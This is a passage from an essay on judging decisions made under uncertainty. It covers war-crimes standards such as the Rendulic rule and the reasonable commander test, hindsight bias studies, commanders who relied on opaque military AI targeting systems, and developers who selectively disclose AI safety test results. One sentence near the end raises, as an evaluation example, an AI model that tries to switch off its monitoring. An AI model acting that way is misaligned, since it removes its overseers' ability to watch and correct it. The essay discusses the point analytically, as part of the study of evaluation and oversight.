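The judges cited little legal authority for the rule, but states adopted it. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that protects civilians in war, defines a military target partly by the advantage an attack offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time". When Britain, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands joined the treaty, they made declarations that support judging commanders on the information available to them. According to Hayashi, national laws and influential military manuals now reflect the same principle.

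### The reasonable commander

Later law requires more than the Rendulic judges did, because a rule that required only honesty would excuse a commander who sincerely believed something absurd. The standard formulation comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years from September 1992, while they shelled the city and snipers fired on its people. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) ruled that an attack on a military target is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

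This test protects the commander from being judged in hindsight, because the imagined person is in his circumstances and doesn't know what happened later. It also sets a minimum for competence. Because the imagined person is reasonably well informed, a commander cannot excuse himself by saying that he never asked what was in the building or that he misread a clear report. The Galić judges added that people who plan an attack must take all feasible precautions to verify that the target is military. In Parfit's terms, the test concerns evidence-relative wrongness, but it also requires the commander to collect some of the evidence.

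In *Empathy at War*, the legal scholar Valentin Jeutner (2024) distinguishes whether an act was reasonable from whether the commander acted as a reasonable commander would have. A reviewer can answer the first question by comparing the value of delaying the Soviet army with the loss of thousands of homes. The second requires the reviewer to imagine the long retreat, with half the commander's army gone and no aircraft able to see the enemy. Jeutner argues that the purpose of the reasonable commander test is to make reviewers take this perspective.

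The harder question is whose perspective counts. Rendulic later complained that he had to justify his conduct to people who by their own admission had not "the slightest idea of war". But if the reasonable commander is simply a typical officer, the test may excuse bad habits that the whole profession shares. Hayashi reports the argument that a test drawing on the experience of everyone affected by war, including civilians, might give commanders more predictable guidance. Psychological studies cited by Jeutner suggest that people with power are less likely to take other people's perspectives. If so, a commander may imagine the civilians' situation badly, and a reviewer who fully adopts his viewpoint will do the same.

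### Nasu's case for deference

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks outside reviewers have strayed too far from the Rendulic rule. *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (Nasu, 2025) argues that armies and reviewers now in effect apply two versions of the same law. Soldiers, he says, learn to act on a good-faith assessment of the information they have, while tribunals and commissions of inquiry later infer a violation from the destruction and civilian deaths. He argues that nobody should be condemned for acting within the law as it applied at the time of the decision.

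Nasu gives three reasons for deference, which he also sets out in the Lieber Institute's *Judging Battlefield Conduct* (2025). Commanders work under great uncertainty and have little control over events. Civilians die because of errors, equipment failures or an enemy who fights from among them, so a bad outcome reveals little about the decision. He therefore considers reasonableness standards ill-suited to reviewing targeting decisions.

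Reviewers also rarely see the intelligence behind an attack. Most states forbid sharing it without authorisation, and the attack often destroys any evidence that the enemy was using the site. A court in The Hague found the June 2007 bombing of a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, indiscriminate because there was too little data to lead a reasonable commander to classify the compound as a military target. Nasu objects that this made the government prove its innocence with operational secrets. A joint investigation by the United Nations mission and Afghanistan's human rights commission had found no violation.

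His remaining reason is that reviewers usually lack military training, so they are poorly placed to judge how much a target was worth, what risk to civilians was acceptable, or what else the commander could have done to check. The case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina supports him. The trial judges presumed that any shell landing more than 200 metres from a known military target in the town of Knin was evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges found this method flawed, partly because it ignored moving targets such as military trucks and tanks.

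Nasu therefore concludes that reviewers who lack military expertise or sufficient information should defer to commanders' professional judgement. He argues that they should find a violation only when verifiable evidence shows that the target could not have been military, or that nothing could have justified the civilian deaths, and that they should not lower the standard of proof or make governments justify themselves. He thinks the rule of law requires this restraint, because law should be predictable, treat both sides equally and rest on facts that a court can establish.

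Nasu's reasons are strongest when a court is trying one officer for one attack, where the accuser should bear the burden of proof. But an evaluator can still say what was reasonable under uncertainty, as Jill's choice of the safe drug showed. Hayashi reads modern law as requiring a mistake to be reasonable as well as honest.

Judges who lack military training do not have to defer to commanders either. Courts judge surgeons and engineers with the help of expert witnesses. Corn, a law professor and retired US Army officer, argues that judges deciding whether an attack was indiscriminate should ask military experts about the operational context. An independent officer could have told the Gotovina trial judges about moving targets before they settled on 200 metres. Courts can obtain expertise more easily than secret intelligence, so the argument for deference depends mainly on the missing evidence.

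States create much of that shortage of information themselves. Nasu notes that the ICTY could require governments to produce information because the UN Security Council had set it up with binding powers, whereas most other courts must rely on cooperation. The shortage therefore depends partly on what powers states are willing to give a court. If courts deferred more when information was secret, a government with something to hide would have a reason to classify more. The Finnmark case shows the danger of deferring, because the judges did not test a plausible military explanation from the man who had most to gain from it.

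When evidence is missing, a reviewer can also say that nobody has proved a violation, which is weaker than finding that the commander acted lawfully. The distinction matters to the victims and to anyone deciding whether to change the army's procedures. Clausewitz similarly advises that when an event's causes are unknown, the investigation should go as far as the evidence allows and then stop without a conclusion, because the real harm comes from making the known facts explain more than they can.

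Critics of deference worry most about impunity, and Nasu accepts that his approach leaves an accountability gap. He replies that the law of war is largely self-regulating and depends on disciplined armies that apply it in good faith. He warns that states will lose confidence in the law if reviewers overreach, and cites as an early sign an appeal by the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross for states to renew their commitment to it. The appeal is evidence that commitment is weak, but not that strict reviewers weakened it. Self-regulation also protects civilians least when an army does not want to regulate itself, which is when outside review is most needed.

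The Hostage judges gave another argument against deferring to commanders. When the defendants said they hadn't known of killings in territory they occupied, the judges held that a commanding general must demand further reports if the ones he receives are incomplete. If he does not, "he is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". They applied this to Wilhelm List, who had received reports of the unlawful killing of thousands of people and had called nobody to account. Additional Protocol I likewise requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Judging a commander by what he knew therefore includes judging whether he did enough to find out.

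This duty also makes the outsider's task easier. An outsider can't observe what a commander was thinking, but requests for reconnaissance, unanswered questions and unread reports leave evidence. The outsider still has to know what was feasible. A judge who thinks Rendulic should have sent up aircraft, for example, has to ask whether they could have flown in an Arctic winter.

Nasu accepts one kind of inference from results: repeated failures can be evidence of carelessness even when a single failure proves little. He cites a claims commission set up after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which examined four Eritrean air sorties against the airfield at Mekele. Two of them dropped cluster bombs on a civilian neighbourhood instead. The commission could not determine whether the cause was a programming error or bad targeting data, and refused to find that Eritrea had attacked civilians deliberately.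 But it did find "a lack of essential care", made worse by Eritrea's failure to prevent a recurrence. It also drew adverse inferences from Eritrea's refusal to provide information.

The commission reached a useful verdict without the commander's secret information. The visible facts were enough to hold a state responsible, and the commission left open who was personally to blame. This seems a better model than general deference to commanders. Outsiders can judge patterns, procedures and the response to earlier failures with some confidence, while being much more cautious about judging one person's decision in a single attack.

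### Can judges set aside what they know?

Both the Rendulic rule and the reasonable commander test depend on people's ability to ignore an outcome when told to. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s, and their findings largely support Clausewitz's doubts about it.

Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students were not told how it ended, while others were told one of several outcomes, depending on their group. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Those who did not know the ending put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing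 the outcome, and they still gave inflated estimates. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment with 890 people and found the same bias.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless. A judge could estimate the odds correctly and still think worse of a decision because it turned out badly.

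Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated this second effect by stating the odds. In one of their cases, a surgeon performs an operation that could relieve a heart patient's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. The patient recovers in one version and dies in the other. The students who judged the case knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, yet across five studies they rated decisions, and the people who made them, more favourably when things turned out well. When asked, participants said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect with 692 people. Outcome bias also rewards luck, so a reckless commander whose gamble succeeds may never face an inquiry.

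The closest experiment to a courtroom is by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. Their participants had to decide whether a city should pay for bridge tenders, the staff who operate a drawbridge, as a precaution against flood damage. One group saw the evidence at an imaginary planning hearing before the winter. Another saw the same expert testimony at a trial after the flood had happened. A third saw the trial with an extra warning from the judge about the difficulty of estimating the likelihood of an event that has already occurred. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) gives the results:

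| Group | Share saying the city should pay for bridge tenders |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% |
| After the flood (both trial groups) | 56.9% |

About a third of the participants would therefore have condemned the city only because the flood happened. The judge's warning did not remove the effect. Kamin and Rachlinski note that most participants judging in hindsight found the decision negligent, while three quarters of those judging in foresight thought it correct. Later studies of negligence, including Hastie and Viscusi (1998) and Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), found the same tendency. Hastie and Viscusi also found that professional judges were less susceptible than jurors, so training or experience may help somewhat.

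Revising a risk estimate after an outcome can be reasonable. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 5.5%. If a flood then happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the true risk was 10% from 1/2 to 10/11, and her overall estimate to about 9.2%. The city should use the new figure when it plans for next winter. But the officials did not have it when they made their decision, so it would be unfair to blame them for not using it.

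In everyday cases this kind of learning is hard to separate from bias. Fischhoff's design helps separate them because he told different groups that different outcomes had occurred. At most one of those outcomes was true, yet being told of any one of them raised people's estimates of its probability. Knowing the outcome still affected people when he asked them to set it aside, as judges are legally required to do.

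The bias affects insiders too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Even an honest commander who testifies after the war has the same problem. Deferring to his recollection would not remove the bias, and nobody could check for it.

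Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, showed that people find it hard to ignore privileged knowledge even when using it loses them money. One group of students forecast companies' earnings from past financial data. A second group, who knew the actual earnings, traded assets whose value depended on the first group's forecasts. The traders did best if they ignored the actual earnings, but their estimates of the forecasts leaned towards those figures. Market competition cut the error by about half.

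The effect makes insiders poor judges of what an outsider could have worked out. A developer who knows about a flaw may think any competent evaluator should have found it, and one who knows why a strange test result is harmless may not see why it alarms others. So an insider who calls an outside verdict obviously wrong may be sincere but underestimate how much of the explanation was available only inside the company.

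Since a warning does so little, a better safeguard is to control when reviewers learn the outcome. An inquiry could give some reviewers only the file as it stood before the decision, ask them what they would have done, and record their answers before telling them the outcome. This copies the conditions of Kamin and Rachlinski's planning hearing. It works only if the file is complete and does not reveal the outcome, which is difficult when the battle is famous. Holding an inquiry also suggests that something went wrong, so the reviewers should be given some ordinary decisions to judge as well.

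### What wargame umpires record

Organisers of wargames face a related problem, because someone has to rule on moves that have no known correct result. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces their methods back to the Prussian games of the 1820s, in which umpires used tables and dice to decide the effect of, for example, cannon fire on a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because applying the rules took too long. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) describes how this freer style spread as other countries took up wargaming after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. Modern handbooks still distinguish rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules, from free adjudication, which follows the umpire's professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, an umpire may overrule the result given by the rules.

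Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, gives two main reasons why these methods fail on unfamiliar problems. Organisers treat umpires as impartial controllers, although umpires are the dominant players, and treat the players' decisions as the main output of the game. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin recommends studying the umpires' behaviour as closely as the players' and treating the reasoning behind decisions as the most important output. A player's choice may succeed because of a lucky roll, but the reasons for it show whether the player understood the situation.

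Epstein used AI umpires to measure how much the umpire's method matters. He took 378 player actions from nine games and kept the dice rolls fixed, so any change in outcome had to come from the ruling. When the same AI judged the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16% under the free method. A panel of four AI judges reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but most of these differences cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only 8. The experiment measured consistency and cannot show which rulings were right, since a rigid rule can be consistently wrong, as the 200-metre rule was in the Gotovina trial.

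Umpires can write down the reason for each ruling and the main assumptions behind it, take turns umpiring, and open the record to review after the game. Reviewers of a military decision could do the same, so that others can see whether a harsh verdict rests on something the commander could have known.

Commanders can also record, before the outcome is known, what they believe, how confident they are, what they have tried to find out and which alternatives they have rejected. Hindsight cannot distort such a record, so a reviewer can use it to judge how careful a decision was, whether or not it succeeded. Results still matter, because repeated failures may reveal a fault that the written reasons do not show, as at Mekele.

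People who expect a review will also write with the reviewer in mind. Rendulic's order of 29 October 1944 gave military necessity as the reason for destroying Finnmark, so a tribunal that relied on the written reason alone would have acquitted him whether or not he believed it. A better test is whether the commander acted as though he believed his stated reason. If Rendulic had burned Finnmark only to slow a Soviet advance, the destruction should have been heaviest where he expected an attack and eased as the threat receded.

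## Judging people who relied on an opaque AI system

Rendulic knew why he ordered the burning of Finnmark, though he may have lied about it later. A commander who attacks a building because an AI system marked it as a weapons store may be unable to explain why the system marked it, even if she is honest. To judge her by what she knew at the time, a reviewer has to find out what she knew about both the system and the building.

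Wood and Rebera distinguish two ways a system can be opaque. It is opaque in practice when an expert could in theory understand it, but it has too many connections to check, or the developer retrains it so often that each version is obsolete before anyone finishes studying it. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. An army can be at fault for not studying a system when it had the time and staff to do so, but not for failing to understand a system that is opaque in principle.

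### What gets lost on the way to the reviewer

Suppose a company builds a system that labels vehicles in drone footage as rocket launchers or ordinary lorries. In the company's tests it is right 95% of the time overall, but only 70% for vehicles under tarpaulins, which make up 5% of the test images. The engineers know about this weakness, but they may not know which features of an image the system relies on, and these can be surprising. Devitt (2022) describes a model that learned to predict serious covid from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The sickest patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model used a patient's position to predict risk.

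The procurement office that buys the system sees a summary with the 95% figure but not the breakdown behind it. Additional Protocol I requires its member states to review the legality of new weapons, which should at least leave a written record. But Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, point out that Israel has not ratified the treaty and so is not bound by this requirement.

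The commander gets a training course, a manual and a screen. If half the vehicles in her district are under tarpaulins, the system's accuracy there falls to about 83%, and she cannot work this out from the 95% in the manual. But she does spend weeks watching the system work in that district, which neither the engineers nor the procurement office had done.

The reviewer arrives last and may find only a log with a time, a label and a confidence score. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if the system has changed since the attack, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. The reviewer has only the commander's testimony about what she learned from watching the system.

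The reviewer can end up with a poor picture even if nobody in this chain lies, and the commander is the easiest to blame because she acted last. Devitt warns that operators can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a larger system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In her view, poorly informed people are blameworthy only if they kept themselves uninformed. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the commander asked how the system performed in conditions like hers, and what answer she got. If she asked and the procurement office repeated the 95% figure, most of the fault lies with the people who had the breakdown of that figure or could have demanded it.

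### A recommendation on the commander's screen

Many military AI systems analyse information and recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that these decision-support systems also change how that person thinks. This gives a reason to doubt what people often assume, that the systems are less worrying than autonomous weapons because someone can catch their mistakes.

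The reasonable commander standard governs how a commander weighs the civilian harm she expects from an attack against its military advantage. Dorsey thinks this weighing depends too much on context to be reduced to numbers. If a system first estimates that an attack will kill eight civilians, the commander may anchor on that figure, adjusting it slightly when new information arrives instead of reassessing the attack. She may also trust the system too readily, and a long list of targets may leave her no time to verify each one. Over the years she may lose the ability to make the assessment without help.

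Some armies already used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". An attack expected to kill fewer civilians than this number did not need higher-level approval. Dorsey fears that commanders will treat such a number as settling whether an attack is proportionate, and that AI systems will spread this habit faster and more widely.

Dorsey bases her argument on biases that researchers have found in other settings, and she does not measure whether commanders decide worse with these systems than without them. An officer can also anchor on a human analyst's estimate, and Dorsey accepts that the systems can sometimes help protect civilians. But if most officers come to defer to the same system, that deference could pass the reasonable commander test because it is common in the profession, unless reviewers compare the commander with an officer who understands the system's limits.

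Dorsey's recommendations are for armies and developers, but they suggest questions a court should ask. Did the commander form her own view of the likely harm, or adopt the system's estimate? Did she know what the estimate left out? When the situation changed, did she reconsider the attack itself or only the estimate?

### The system as a subordinate

A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" under this doctrine. The duty to train subordinates would become a duty to make sure the system has been properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor the system and override it when necessary. The duty to discipline would apply to the people responsible for the system, because a program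 can't be disciplined. Commanders would also have to ask for missing information, as the Hostage judges required of List, rather than blindly accept a system's recommendations.

If an officer orders an attack on civilians because a system wrongly labelled them as fighters, she may have made an honest mistake of fact. Scharf and Bazzy propose that the court ask whether her reliance on the system was justified given its known limitations. That is fairer than asking whether she can explain the output, since it may be that no one can.

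Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to score people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. According to press reports they cite, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 men, and the army used it widely once its accuracy had reached 90%. Analysts reportedly often spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. The Israeli army has disputed the reports and says its analysts examine each target independently.

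If the reports are right, the officers did not need to understand the algorithm to know that it was often wrong. An error rate of one in ten among 37,000 people means 3,700 mistakes, so a court could ask what the officers did to find them. The 90% accuracy figure is itself uncertain. One source told reporters that the numbers kept changing because they depended on "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A commander who relied on the figure would also have had to know which definition it was based on.

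Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think that no commander can meet the "should have known" standard for an autonomous AI system. They would instead make the officials who approve weapons criminally liable if the resulting violations were objectively foreseeable. The disagreement shrinks once a court distinguishes a particular error from a known risk. No commander could predict which covered lorry the system would mislabel, but one who knew that it did badly with them could have ordered a second check.

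Scharf and Bazzy also want courts to treat developers and procurement officers as commanders in effect. This stretches the doctrine of command responsibility a long way, since it traditionally applies to superiors with effective control over their subordinates, and an engineer who finished work on a system two years before an attack has no such control. Their other proposal is to prosecute such people as accessories, based on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who had supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. But Katanga knowingly helped a group with a shared criminal purpose, and most engineers who build a faulty system do not.

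They are also inconsistent about how much an accessory must know. In some passages they would punish people who knowingly contributed to unlawful attacks, and in others people who should have known. Only the second rule discourages people from staying ignorant. Under the first, a procurement officer is safer if he never asks for the breakdown behind the 95% figure.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

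Courts have tried few cases about people who relied on AI, so researchers have tested how people would judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public, none recruited as radiologists. The participants acted as jurors in two malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI, while the other four varied whether an AI system had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rate. These are the results that Brown University gives for the brain bleed:

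| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed every time, but jurors judged the miss much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. The harsher judgment may be justified, because a warning is evidence and someone who overrules one should have a reason. How good the reason must be depends on how often the warnings are false. Suppose 20 scans in every 1,000 show a bleed, and an AI system flags 18 of them along with 49 healthy scans. About 73% of its warnings are then false, so a radiologist who overrules one will usually be right. Jurors who know only that the AI found this bleed can't take into account how often its warnings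 are false.

According to Bernstein, people who learned that the AI makes mistakes were also more sympathetic to radiologists who disagreed with it. He suspects that people who aren't told this think of AI as "magic". A court should give jurors the error rate, but it should also find out whether the radiologist knew it, because radiologists can't rely on a figure they have never seen.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's procedure affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026) reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when he had also read it once before seeing the warning. A first reading made without the AI is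 good evidence that he formed his own opinion, and an outsider can check that it happened. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because they risk too much if they turn out to be wrong. Patients would then have unnecessary scans and tests. A commander with the same fear might approve an attack she would otherwise have stopped.

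Based on these experiments, people judging a commander will probably compare her with the AI and be influenced by its error rate and the steps she took. But the experiments can't be used to predict how often a tribunal would convict. International courts use trained judges, who may respond differently from members of the public. A later scan can confirm that a patient had a bleed, but an attack often destroys the evidence, and, as Nasu pointed out, civilian deaths alone reveal little about the decision. An enemy will also try to deceive a targeting system, so its error rate in battle may differ from the rate measured in tests.

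Most of the findings also concern a radiologist who ignored a correct warning, while the greater fear in war is an officer who acts on a false one. The closest match is the version in which the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake. There, the AI's agreement lowered the share of people siding with the patient only from about 56% to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance, so an officer cannot count on the system's agreement as a defence.

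### What a practised operator knows

An error rate describes how a system performs on average. In Wood and Rebera's comparison with animal handlers, a practised operator also picks up small cues about what the system is doing and will probably do next. Technical explanations of the system's outputs can help someone get to know it, but they cannot replace the experience of working with it.

Wood and Rebera also argue that nobody can fully codify this kind of judgement. If people could write it down as rules, they could program them into the system or into a machine that supervises it. Rules also have exceptions, and recognising an exception takes more than applying another rule. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, while a person notices that he is bathing and hesitates to kill him.

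Machines may still be able to acquire such judgement, since machine learning is largely a way of learning from examples what nobody can write down as rules. But even then, the operator could not put that judgement into a statement for a court.

Wood and Rebera discuss the use of AI systems, not trials, but their view implies that an operator cannot simply pass on to a judge what she learned from using a system. She can testify that she trusted it because it was behaving normally, but a judge who has never used it cannot tell whether she noticed something real, imagined it or made it up afterwards. Giving the judge the same experience would take months, and by then the developer might have retrained the system.

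A careless officer can give the same testimony, so "I knew the system" could become a defence that nobody can check, and it would be safer the more opaque the system is.

The defence is risky for the officer who uses it, because claiming to know a system well also means claiming to know its weaknesses. If she says she could read it as a handler reads a dog, she cannot also say she had no idea it confused covered lorries with rocket launchers.

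A judge can also check people's conduct against Wood and Rebera's own advice. They say that before using an opaque system, a commander should look for a more predictable one or for subordinates who could do the work. If she understands the system only partly, she should restrict where and when it operates, and if she lacks even a minimal understanding, she should not use it. A superior should take the system away from an officer who lacks the judgement to use it well. Orders and messages may show whether the commander and her superior took these steps, even if the judge never acquires the operator's feel for the system.

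### Testing the claim to know a system

Other trained operators can judge whether the cues an officer describes are real. Jenks and Roff consider this essential, and want armies to train enough people that a commander's peers can assess whether she acted reasonably. However, peers may be too lenient.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians, 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

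The physicians' ratings averaged 0.67 points higher than the American public's. The German public was slightly harsher than the American public, so nationality probably doesn't explain the physicians' leniency. All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice than of one who followed it. The physicians' average rating fell from 6.0 to 5.3, and the Americans' from about 5.5 to 4.7. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor followed the advice made no meaningful difference to any group's ratings.

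The physicians may have been more lenient because they understood how hard such decisions are, or because they sympathised with a colleague. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the case had no agreed correct answer. A military review could test its panel by including a few files in which the operator is known to have been careless. If the officers excuse those operators too, their opinion of the real case is worth little.

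Usage logs provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's sympathy. They can show how long an operator looked at each recommendation, how often she overruled the system and how often she was right to do so. An officer who approved every target within twenty seconds was probably not using subtle knowledge of the system. But operators may also rarely overrule a system because it works well, so a reviewer needs to know how many of its recommendations were wrong. The army should also keep a copy of the exact version of the system used, so that experts can run it again.

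Training records are easier to check but prove less. A record that an officer passed a course on the right version of the system and learned about its known faults is enough to refute a claim that nobody told her about them. It doesn't establish that she had the judgement Wood and Rebera describe, because on their account that judgement comes from experience and character.

The best test is to have operators write down predictions before they know the results. Suppose a system labels 200 vehicles in an exercise and gets 20 wrong, and an operator marks 30 of the labels as doubtful. Someone marking 30 at random would catch about 3 of the errors. If she catches 15, she knows something about the system beyond its overall error rate, even if she cannot explain how. A judge can accept this evidence without sharing her skill, just as a court can rely on a sniffer dog's record without knowing what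 the dog smells.

Such a record of forecasts shows that an operator has the skill, but not that she used it on the night of an attack, when she may have been exhausted. It also loses value once the developer retrains the system. Nobody can expect an officer under fire to write down forecasts, so armies would have to collect most of them during exercises and routine work. A court should not hold the lack of a record against an officer whose army never collected them.

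## When the judged party selects the evidence

An operator's record of forecasts is useful to a judge only if nobody picked which exercises to include. An operator who marks labels at random catches about 3 of the 20 errors in a typical exercise. In the best of ten exercises, the same operator will catch between 5 and 6 on average. If an army shows the court only that exercise, guesswork will look like skill, even though everything in the file is true.

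An AI developer can do the same by running forty safety tests and publishing only the thirty that went well. Even if it describes each one accurately, readers will think better of the model than all forty results would justify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, identifies selective testing and disclosure as a problem. Outsiders usually have little to check a developer's results against. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined almost 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test) and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, and the gaps were widest where developers reported on their own models.

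### Why hiding bad results should fail

Economists have asked whether a suspicious reader can solve this problem without a law forcing disclosure. Suppose the quality of developers' systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own system's quality and can prove it to an evaluator or stay silent, but cannot lie.

1. If every developer stays silent, the evaluator can only assume the average, 50.
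2. Developers above 50 then gain by disclosing, so they do.
3. The silent ones now lie between 0 and 50, so the evaluator reads silence as 25.
4. Developers between 25 and 50 disclose, and the evaluator reads silence as 12.5.

After seven cuts of this kind, silence is worth less than 1 point, and eventually only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981.

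*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news from a buyer who understands sellers' motives. A seller can always get his product's true value by disclosing everything, so no seller accepts less. Such a buyer also values products correctly on average, so if no seller gets less than the true value, none can get more.

If Milgrom's proof applied to AI evaluation, an evaluator could treat every withheld result as the worst possible one, and developers would have no reason to complain. But the proof relies on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom himself calls the second assumption extreme.

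Readers must also be suspicious enough of missing results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where one player knew a fact and could reveal it to another or withhold it. The informed players showed good news and hid bad news. Many uninformed players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone who reads a developer's report once, before deciding whether to buy a system, gets no such feedback. A developer can therefore benefit from hiding results even when everyone knows that they exist.

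### Evidence that may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. According to *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Kevin Smith of Stanford, Dye's explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so one with bad news can pretend to have none.

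Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that half of all developers have evidence of their system's quality. Those with evidence disclose it if it is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stay silent. The silent group then consists of two kinds of developer:

- Those without evidence make up 1/2 of all developers and have an average quality of 1/2.
- Those hiding evidence make up *t*/2 of all developers and have an average quality of *t*/2.

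The average quality of the whole silent group is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) ÷ (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) ÷ (2 + 2*t*).

A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average has to equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers whose evidence is worse than this stay silent, and unravelling stops.

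Of 1,000 developers, 500 have no evidence, 293 disclose theirs and 207 hide it. The evaluator rates all 707 silent developers at 0.41, which is correct on average. But those hiding evidence deserve about 0.21 and those without any deserve 0.50, so everything gained by hiding evidence comes at the expense of developers who have none.

The threshold falls as evidence becomes more common. If *u* is the share of developers without evidence, the same calculation gives *t* = √*u* ÷ (1 + √*u*).

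| Share of developers with evidence | Quality below which they hide it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even a small doubt about whether a developer has evidence protects the worst systems. If 99% of developers have evidence, those with the worst 9% of systems can still withhold it, because the evaluator can't distinguish them from the few that have none.

If an evaluator asks whether an AI model ever tries to switch off its monitoring and the developer supplies no internal test results, the developer may have run the test and disliked the answer, or may never have run it. Courts face the same difficulty with a witness who says they can't remember. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when the listener doesn't know what the speaker knows. It uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives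 were still unclear some ten years later.

If the developer had to list every test, the evaluator would be in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. The list would only need to give each test's name, its date and the version of the model, so the developer could keep dangerous or commercially valuable details confidential. If the developer withheld the result of a listed test, the evaluator would know that a result existed and could reason as Grossman and Milgrom describe.

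Such a list helps only if it is complete. An evaluator could check it against records of computer use and what staff say, and could require the developer to enter each test before running it, so that nobody can leave out a test after seeing the result. Developers would also need a clear rule about what counts as a test, since engineers often try things informally. And a duty to list tests gives a cautious company a reason not to run the ones it might fail. For the most serious risks, a regulator would therefore have to require certain tests as well as a list.

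### The best of ten

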